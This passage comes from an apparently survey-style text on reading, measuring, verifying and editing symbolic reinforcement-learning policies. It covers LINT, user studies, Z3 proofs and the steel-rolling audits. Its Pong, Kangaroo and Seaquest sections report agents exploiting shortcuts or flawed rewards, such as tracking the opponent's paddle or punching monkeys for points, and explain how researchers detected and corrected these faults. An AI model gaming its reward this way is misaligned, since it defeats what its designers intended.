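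Each measure also misses some of what makes a program hard to read. Running time understates how much harder an oblique tree is to follow than an ordinary one, because a processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.0137 about as quickly as it checks whether 0.0137 is above 0.01, while a person takes longer to multiply. Replacing "velocity" with "s[1]" and deleting the comments reduces a program's size in bytes but makes it harder to read. The small network takes up only 12 lines, but a person who has read all 76 numbers may still have no idea how it lands the craft.

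The method does not yet cover programs with loops, such as those for the robot Karel. When the number of repetitions depends on the state, the unfolded program has a different length at every step, so it has no single size.

### Readability against return

Kohler and colleagues used these measures to draw trade-off curves. For each task, they took the highest-return policy from each kind of student, ran it for 100 new episodes, and plotted its return against its running time and size.

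Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs in the version that lists the objects on the screen, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17. None of the student policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs. The threshold for solving HalfCheetah was a modest return of 3,000, compared with the 8,898 earned by the trained network that Ringer and Tokic used. Kohler and colleagues say they lowered some thresholds they considered too strict, especially for the robots.

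The failure on Seaquest shows that replacing pixels with a list of objects isn't always enough to make a short policy work. The game may still have a readable policy, because the students were all small and imitated a DQN. The experiment didn't test policies with a different strategy or programs with loops.

To find out which tasks allow readable policies, Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict a policy's running time and size from facts about the task. The number of inputs was the most important fact for both, with 81% of the total importance for running time and 36% for size. Part of this follows from the measures themselves. A linear policy needs one multiplication per input for every action, so it takes longer to run on a task with more inputs, even if the task is no harder to understand.

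More readable policies sometimes performed as well as less readable ones, or better. On LunarLander, return stayed level up to a point as policies became more readable. In Pong, only the more readable policies won. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. Their standard training settings may also have suited trees better than networks in this game, since trees tended to do better across the Atari games.

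No kind of policy had the best trade-off between return and readability on every task. By both measures, the best choice was a small network on LunarLander and a tree in Pong. If the two measures capture readability accurately, choosing a tree because trees are considered interpretable may therefore reduce return without making the policy easier to read.

A person who checks an agent at work would have to read its policy at every step, so Kohler and colleagues also added up the policy's running time over whole episodes. The trade-offs stayed the same, but the total is hard to interpret because a policy's skill affects how long an episode lasts. In Acrobot, a better policy finishes sooner and so appears easier to read. In CartPole, a better policy keeps the episode going and so appears harder to read. A policy that balances the pole for 500 steps requires 50 times as much reading as a policy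 of the same length that drops it after 10.

### Having language models rebuild the program

Bashir and colleagues replace the human reader with a language model. Their score, LINT, rests on the idea that a readable program should survive translation into ordinary language and back:

1. One copy of the model, the explainer, gets the program and a description of its language, and writes an explanation for someone who doesn't know programming. It may include numbers but must not go line by line.
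2. A second copy checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the explainer has to try again.
3. A third copy gets only the explanation and the description of the language, and writes five programs from it.
4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original program and the closest of the five.

The model was the 2023 version of GPT-4. Bashir and colleagues had no human ratings to compare the scores with, so they made programs deliberately hard to read and checked whether the scores fell.

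The first test used ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting a list or finding prime numbers, and ten winning entries from a contest for the most unreadable C code, which solve the same problems. GPT-4 rebuilt all of the ordinary programs and none of the contest winners.

The second test used policies for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. A search algorithm wrote 20 of the policies and people wrote 10. Bashir and colleagues added code that does nothing, 10 or 23 lines for the algorithm's policies and 38 or 71 for the human-written ones. The table shows how closely the rebuilt programs matched the originals.

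| | No added code | Some | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-written policies, same action | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Search-written policies, same match result | 84% | 70.5% | 49% |
| Human-written policies, same action | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| Human-written policies, same match result | 95% | 84% | 80% |

Two different policies from the search-written group choose the same action 73.3% of the time on average, because so many actions in this game send workers to collect resources. So with 23 useless lines added, the explanation was no more useful than picking another policy at random.

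The scores fall as they should, but a score based on line count would fall too, because the harder versions are longer. The C programs are better evidence that LINT measures something besides length. In the example Bashir and colleagues print, the readable version has 13 lines and the unreadable one has four.

A high score may still not mean that anyone has understood the policy. GPT-4's explanation of one MicroRTS policy mentions two Workers, up to 8 Heavy units, up to 100 Light units and the number 25 for harvesting, the same numbers in the same order as in the code. A second model can put them back into code, a task that doesn't require understanding why the strategy wins. The rule against line-by-line explanations is meant to prevent this, but the checker tests only for jargon.

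The score also depends on the model. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games than a policy's intended readers, or less knowledge of an unusual programming language. They advise against using LINT as a search target and regard user studies as the gold standard. Current models are much better at reading code than GPT-4 was in 2023, and would probably rebuild some programs that it could not. Those programs would score higher without being any easier for people to read, so scores from different models are not comparable.

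LINT needs at least seven calls to the model per program, so the 40,000 distilled policies would need at least 280,000. Kohler and colleagues rejected it as inefficient for experiments on that scale.

### Asking people to trace a policy

Silva and colleagues ran one of the first studies in which people worked through policies of this kind. They gave 15 people three policies for CartPole: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants predicted what the agent would do in each of five states. The researchers also timed the participants and had them rate statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7.

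Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network, and finished both significantly faster (p < 0.0001 in each case). But Silva and colleagues reported only ratings and times, not how many predictions were correct, and people can make wrong predictions quickly and confidently.

Silva and colleagues had reduced the network's weights to zeros and ones to spare participants the arithmetic. This should have made the network easier to use, so it strengthens the result. They later showed participants the real network, and participants consistently said they would have given up if they had had to use it. Yet the real network had no hidden layer or activation functions, so it only computed a weighted sum for each action, as the nine-number valley policy does. Policies that researchers describe as simple linear rules may therefore seem unusable to other people.

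Paleja and colleagues did check the answers, in the 2023 version of their work on control trees. Their 34 participants had an average age of 25 and took part online. The policies drove a simulated car, either on a ring road with several lanes or on a stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan. Each participant worked with three versions:

- a control tree, drawn as a diagram
- the same kind of tree written out as a paragraph, with one set of conditions and its result for each leaf
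- a neural network

For each version, participants calculated the policy's acceleration and lane change for three inputs, for a maximum score of six. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also much faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < 0.001). The pattern was similar on both roads.

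The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any measure, although Paleja and colleagues had expected the paragraph to help people unfamiliar with tree diagrams. This suggests that the format matters less than the rules themselves, but a study of 34 people could easily miss a modest difference.

Two other predictions failed. Participants did not improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate on the first of the three inputs, perhaps because they grew tired or because the first input came from early in the drive, when there were fewer cars. Nor did it help to see a picture of the traffic. Accuracy was slightly lower with the picture than without it, for all three versions. (Different people saw the two conditions and the two roads. If the groups were equal, each combination had only eight or nine people.)

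The study compared trees with networks, but it didn't compare small trees with large ones. Paleja and colleagues list this as a limitation, saying it is unclear how a tree's depth and the number of inputs in its leaves relate to its interpretability. So neither this study nor Silva and colleagues' can show whether people would find a tree with half as many leaves, or half the running time, noticeably easier to understand.

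### The ReShap study

The largest of these studies had 50 participants but tested only one policy. It is part of ReShap, in which Qian and colleagues distilled networks that play Atari games and LunarLander. Participants saw a decision tree and four situations from Ms. Pac-Man, worked out the tree's action in each, and rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues chart the results in an appendix and conclude that their method preserves "human comprehension and trust".

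The study tested no second policy for comparison, so even perfect answers could not show that this tree is easier to follow than another tree or a network. The methods section describes people watching clips of the original agent and the tree and rating their trust in both, but in the experiment as reported, participants rate only the tree.

It is also unclear which tree they saw. According to the appendix, the questions are based on the Ms. Pac-Man tree printed in the paper. That tree first checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then checks features 7 and 11 in the worked example. But the four questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so nobody could evaluate even the first test.

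The questions do fit an older tree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes a study with the same four-question design and 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning. The path printed in that paper tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 at most 6,694.608. The second ReShap question gives 6,892.513, 765.015 and 6,187.522 for these features, which meets all three conditions, so the tree outputs action 7. The ReShap participants most likely worked with this older tree, in which case their answers don't directly show whether people can read the policies whose scores the ReShap paper reports.

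The inputs to either tree are numbers from a neural network that mean nothing to a reader, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. The study therefore tests whether people can follow a flow chart. A participant who has never heard of Ms. Pac-Man can answer all four questions by comparing numbers with up to eight digits, and knowing the game well gives no advantage, because nothing in the tree refers to ghosts, pellets or walls.

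The trust ratings do not fill this gap. People may trust a policy because its diagram looks orderly, or have good reasons to distrust it because they understand it. For example, readers who notice that Videau's formulas for LunarLander would let the main engine drive an upside-down craft into the ground should rate them lower than readers who miss this. A high average rating could mean that the policy is good, that its faults are hard to see, or that participants were polite.

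### From single steps to whole episodes

All three studies asked people to work out single actions, but people can do this without understanding what a policy does over time. The Mountain Car rule that Verma and colleagues print, which probably contains a misprint, is an example. It pushes left if the position is below 0.2498 and the velocity is above 0.0035, and right otherwise. At position −0.5, it pushes left when the velocity is 0.01 and right when the velocity is −0.01. Anyone who can compare two numbers would answer five questions like these correctly, in a few seconds each, and might well agree that the logic is easy to follow. They could still miss that the rule pushes against the car's motion whenever the car picks up speed, so the car never reaches the flag.

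A reader can also understand a policy but do badly at calculating its actions. Someone who understands that the nine-number valley policy roughly pushes the car the way it is already moving can predict most of an episode without arithmetic. The same person might be slow at calculating a single action exactly, and would get it wrong at position 0 with a velocity of 0.05, where the policy coasts. On a tracing test, this person would do worse than someone who calculates carefully but has no idea what the car will do next.

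Paleja and colleagues' result with the traffic pictures fits this distinction. A picture of the road should help people think about driving, but the task was to multiply a speed by a constant, which a picture doesn't make easier.

Predicting a whole episode also takes knowledge that isn't in the policy. Bashir and colleagues give an example from MicroRTS in which the original and rebuilt programs both start by training Workers, because at that stage the player has no barracks in which to train soldiers and cannot afford to build one. The original program trains Workers in an inner loop that runs before anything else, while the rebuilt program has that line in the outer loop, where other purchases could apparently use up the money first. A casual reader would expect the two programs to play differently, and would need to know the prices to see that they start the same way.

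Some researchers have found faults by reading a policy. Videau spotted two in the LunarLander formulas, and Marton and colleagues saw that their grid-world agent was following the wall instead of looking for the goal. Simulations confirmed both readings. But these researchers had built the methods, knew the tasks thoroughly and chose which examples to publish, so we can infer little from their success about how often other people would find such faults, or how many the researchers missed.

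Researchers could measure readability directly by planting a fault in some policies, such as a reversed inequality or a missing input, and counting how many people find it and how many raise false alarms. They could also ask people to predict where the agent will be after 50 steps, or which of two policies will reach the goal. Varying the length of the policies would show whether leaf counts, running times or LINT scores predict people's success.

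Such a study should also compare people who read a symbolic policy with people who spend the same amount of time testing a neural one in a simulator. Asking people to work out a neural policy's behavior from its weights would be unfair, because in practice they can run the policy and watch what it does.

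## Verifying and editing a symbolic policy

People who read a policy can overlook a fault, and a simulation tests only the states that the agent reaches. Formal verification uses software to check every state within chosen bounds. In the simplest query, the user specifies bounds on the state and a forbidden action, and the software checks whether any state within the bounds makes the policy choose that action. The answer is SAT (satisfiable) if the software finds such a state, which is called a counterexample, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if it proves that none exists.

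### A query on a three-leaf tree

Here is an invented tree for landing a craft, with negative speeds meaning that the craft is falling:

```
if height > 0.5:                  engine off    (leaf A)
else if vertical_speed < -0.2:    engine on     (leaf B)
else:                             engine off    (leaf C)
```

Suppose height runs from 0 to 1.5 and vertical speed from −2 to 2. Each test cuts a box of states in two, so the states that reach a given leaf also form a box:

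| Leaf | Height | Vertical speed | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1.5 | −2 to 2 | Off |
| B | 0 to 0.5 | −2 to −0.2 | On |
| C | 0 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 2 | Off |

The engine is never off when the craft's height is below 0.3 and its vertical speed is below −0.3. Only leaves A and C turn the engine off, and leaf A's box contains no heights below 0.3, while leaf C's contains no speeds below −0.3. A query for such a state therefore returns UNSAT. If the query allows heights up to 0.6, it overlaps leaf A's box and returns SAT. One counterexample is a height of 0.55 and a speed of −1.

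A robustness query measures how far the inputs can shift before the action changes, which matters if the sensors are noisy. At a height of 0.4 and a speed of −0.5, the engine is on. The height has to rise by 0.1 to reach leaf A, and the speed has to rise by 0.3 to reach leaf C. The engine therefore stays on as long as neither input is off by more than 0.1.

### Fast for a tree, slow for a network

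Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, showed that software can check the robustness of a single tree in linear time. Paleja and colleagues apply their argument to control policies that test one input at a time:

1. Start at the top of the tree with a box that has one range for each input.
2. At each test, pass a copy of the box down each branch, with the tested input's range cut at the threshold.
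3. At each leaf with a different action, work out how far each input has to shift to get into the box.

Each node requires operations proportional to the number of inputs, d, so a tree with n nodes takes time proportional to n × d. VIPER distilled a 769-node Pong tree with seven inputs, for which n × d is about 5,400.

The formula Paleja and colleagues print for the last step mistakenly uses the smallest shift that a leaf requires, rather than the largest. The smallest shift is zero whenever one of the inputs is already in range. In the example, leaf A requires shifts of 0.1 in height and 0 in speed, so the correct distance is 0.1, but the formula gives 0. Correcting this doesn't change the running time.

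The argument also works if the leaves contain linear formulas. The engine command 2.1 × tilt + 0.2, from one of their LunarLander trees, lies between −0.01 and 0.41 when the tilt is between −0.1 and 0.1. For a formula with more inputs, the software finds the lowest result by setting each input to the end of its range that lowers the result most, and finds the highest result by using the opposite ends.

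Comparing ranges is not enough to check every kind of tree policy. An oblique test cuts a box along a slant, so checking a leaf requires solving a small optimisation problem. For policies that add up the outputs of many trees, checking is NP-complete, which means every known algorithm can take exponentially long in the worst case. The boosted models that kept Acero and Li's robot walking are of this kind. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) avoids this difficulty by restricting ensembles to a form that software can check quickly.

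Paleja and colleagues cite earlier work showing that checking a neural network with ReLU units is also NP-complete. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a network with k units can have up to 2^k combinations of cases, whereas a tree has one case per leaf. The downloadable network for the car in the valley has 512 hidden units. Verification tools rule out many combinations at once, so a particular network may be much quicker to check than the worst case suggests.

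In their 2025 evaluation of distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues measured how verification time grows with the size of a neural network. They generated 500 queries per environment with random bounds on the states and actions, ran them on small ReLU networks, and reported the times for the UNSAT queries. Verification time rose roughly exponentially with network size. The largest network had only two layers of 16 units. Kohler and colleagues did not time trees, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable, so the experiment doesn't measure how much faster a tree would be to verify.

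Random bounds also rarely describe a real danger, and Kohler and colleagues say that designing queries to cover all the risks is an open problem. For example, Videau's LunarLander formula fires the main engine even when the craft is upside down. A single query would reveal this, but someone would have to think to check for it.

### From one decision to a whole episode

The first query on the landing tree proved that the engine is always on when the craft is low and falling fast, but not that the craft lands safely. If the craft drops below 0.5 at a speed of −2 and the engine is weak, it will crash even with the engine on. Proving that it lands safely requires a model of the environment, with equations for how each action changes the state. It also takes much more computation, because a tree with 16 leaves has 16 cases for one decision but up to 16⁴⁰ sequences of cases over 40 steps.

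Bastani and colleagues proved that a VIPER tree playing a simplified Pong keeps returning the ball for as long as the game lasts. The ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the policy moves a paddle along the bottom. The ball's vertical speed is always between 1 and 2, so it takes at most 40 steps to travel down the screen and back up. They therefore only had to prove that a ball starting in the top half always gets back there within 40 steps, because the same proof then applies again from that point.

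The tree had 31 nodes and had played 250 steps without a miss, the maximum score. The physics and the tree are both linear within each of a limited number of cases, so Bastani and colleagues could write the question of whether the tree could miss as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Z3, a standard solver for such formulas, found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen.

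They examined the counterexample and found two repairs. The first added a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the states where the tree went wrong. The second made the paddle one unit longer, which changes the game instead of the policy. They ran the verification again after each repair and proved that the policy never loses. Every check took less than five seconds.

Their other proofs are narrower. For CartPole, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that a tree with a single test keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode and with a linear approximation of the physics.

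Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle at the target state instead of just staying within limits. Neither the network nor the tree distilled from it was stable, although both had earned the maximum return. They therefore distilled a new tree from a conventional engineering controller and looked for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. They found one in 3.9 seconds. Under a polynomial approximation of the physics, it proves stability when every state variable starts within 0.03 of the target. The ten-step proof allowed starting values up to 0.05, so the stability proof may not cover all of them.

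For the Atari version of Pong, they had no equations for the game and could check only robustness. They compared the 769-node tree with a neural network that used the same seven inputs:

| | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each of five random states | Under 2.9 seconds | 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds; one unfinished after an hour |
| Precision of the answer | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

The tree's action stayed the same for shifts up to a limit that ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 across the five states. Five states are a small sample, and robustness does not imply good play, since a policy that never moves the paddle is also perfectly robust.

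### Safe programs that stop working

The largest set of audited policies comes from the steel-rolling study by Siboni and colleagues, first released in March 2026. They checked 174 controllers written by Gemini 2.5 Pro against 11 specifications. Three concern safety and require that a controller never roll the slab thinner than its target, exceed the mill's limit for one pass, or request a negative reduction in thickness. The others cover behavior such as whether a thicker slab gets a larger reduction and whether the rolling speed responds to force or temperature. The audit translates each program into formulas for the Z3 solver where it can, and otherwise runs it on 207 test inputs. It takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

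Z3 proved the three safety specifications for all 174 controllers. At each step, the simulator supplies and enforces a list of permitted reductions, called a mask. The translator could not follow how any controller chose a reduction from this list, so the proofs show that every reduction on the list is safe. They would hold for any program that obeys the mask, which makes them limited evidence about these controllers. Verma and colleagues' proof about the racing car had a similar weakness, because the racing simulator clips the car's controls anyway.

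The best controller also got stuck in 5 of 42 tests outside the conditions used in the search. In one of them, it was rolling a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm and had reached 5.400015 mm, so 3.400015 mm remained to be removed. The controller finishes in one pass only if the remainder is no larger than the maximum permitted reduction, which was 3.4 mm, so it requested a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness did not change, and the controller repeated the request until the episode ended.

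This behaviour satisfies all three safety specifications, as would a controller that never rolls anything. Siboni and colleagues note that one more specification would have caught it, requiring the controller to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask permits a 1 mm pass. To avoid such failures in use, they recommend simulating each job with a few controllers and keeping the best result. A portfolio of four controllers, chosen from the search run that produced the best controller, failed in only one of the 42 tests.

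The audit software had bugs that produced false proofs. An earlier version "proved" for 63 controllers, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. But with a target of 5 mm, the best controller requests a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The translator had skipped code it could not translate and treated the reduction as always zero. Another check compared a fixed formula with itself, so all 174 controllers passed; after the correction, Z3 could prove that property for 98. Siboni and colleagues found and fixed these bugs because they audited so many programs, whereas someone checking a single controller might have trusted the result.

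### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

The best-known fault that researchers have found by reading a policy is in Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained SCoBots, agents that choose actions from relations between objects, and used VIPER to turn each agent's network into a decision tree. Following the tree's path for one game state, they saw that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball.

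The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the paddle and ball are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable input. In ordinary Pong, an agent can therefore score well without tracking the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues tested this by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for the SCoBots and for ordinary neural agents that play from the screen. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing. To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs. The resulting agents could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent.

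Delfosse and colleagues found a different fault in *Kangaroo*, a game in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey. The fault was in the game's reward, which gives more points for punching monkeys on the bottom floor, so the agents did that instead. The researchers added a reward based on the distance to the joey, and the agents trained with it completed the level in every test.

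### Editing the program directly

Both of those corrections changed what the agent trained on. Kohler and colleagues showed in 2024 that people can also edit the finished policy. Their method, INTERPRETER, distills a neural network into a small decision tree and prints it as Python code. Each test in the tree uses either one input or the difference between two.

One of their Pong programs used the opponent's height in one of its six conditions. They replaced it with the ball's height, without retraining. The edited program did as well as before in the original game, and its performance no longer dropped in a version where the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball.

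It is less clear why the edited program works. The condition applies when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half:

```
if opponent_height <= 0.25:
    LEFT
else:
    RIGHT
```

Judging by the rest of the program, heights are measured from the top of the screen, LEFT moves the paddle down and RIGHT moves it up. The original program therefore moved its paddle down when the opponent was high and up when the opponent was low. The edited program responds to the ball's height in the same way. Someone who only read the edit would probably expect the paddle to follow the ball, so the tests are much better evidence for this repair than the code is.

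In *Seaquest*, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the agents mostly fought sharks because the game rewarded that. Kohler and colleagues noticed this from the inputs that mattered most to the program and from watching the agents play. They added two lines at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The condition presumably detects a diver on board. While it holds, the submarine only rises and never shoots, whatever is in its way. With the edit, the share of tests in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. That figure doesn't measure how the edit affected the score or the number of submarines lost.

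Adding a rule at the top of the program was much easier than changing the rest would have been. One of the program's existing conditions subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height and compares the result with 1.24, and nobody could tell from the game what a better threshold would be. Siboni and colleagues' best controller could also mislead an editor, because changing the numbers in its "conservative" rule would have no effect when that rule can never apply.

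In *Tennis*, where the player changes sides, no single program matched the network, so Kohler and colleagues distilled one program for each side of the net and wrote a line that switches between them. The combined program beat a single program of the same total size.

Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated four kinds of Pong policy in a study of whether people consider such programs easy to correct. INTERPRETER's policies got the highest rating, but the participants did not have to correct anything and were told in the instructions that they did not have to read the policies carefully. Asking people to repair planted faults would be a better test.

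### What a proof about a copy covers

Many of these trees are approximate copies of a neural network. A proof about such a tree does not carry over to the network, because the two may disagree on unknown inputs, as Rudin argued about approximate explanations. Extending the proof would require showing that the tree and the network agree everywhere within the query's bounds, which is another neural network verification problem with the difficulties described above.

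In Bastani and colleagues' simplified Pong, the counterexample that made the tree miss the ball did not affect the original network, but they note that they could not know whether the network had other counterexamples. The repaired tree provably never loses, while they had proved nothing about the network.

The proof is useful if people deploy the tree itself, but the tree may perform much worse than the network on tasks such as controlling a simulated robot. The proof also assumes the tree's inputs are correct, so it doesn't cover mistakes by an object detector.

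Reading a symbolic copy of a network can still help people find the network's faults, provided they test the network itself. Delfosse and colleagues' tree came from an agent that receives a list of objects, so it could not show how agents that play from the screen make decisions. But reading the tree gave them the idea of hiding the opponent, and when they tried this with the screen-based agents, those agents failed too.
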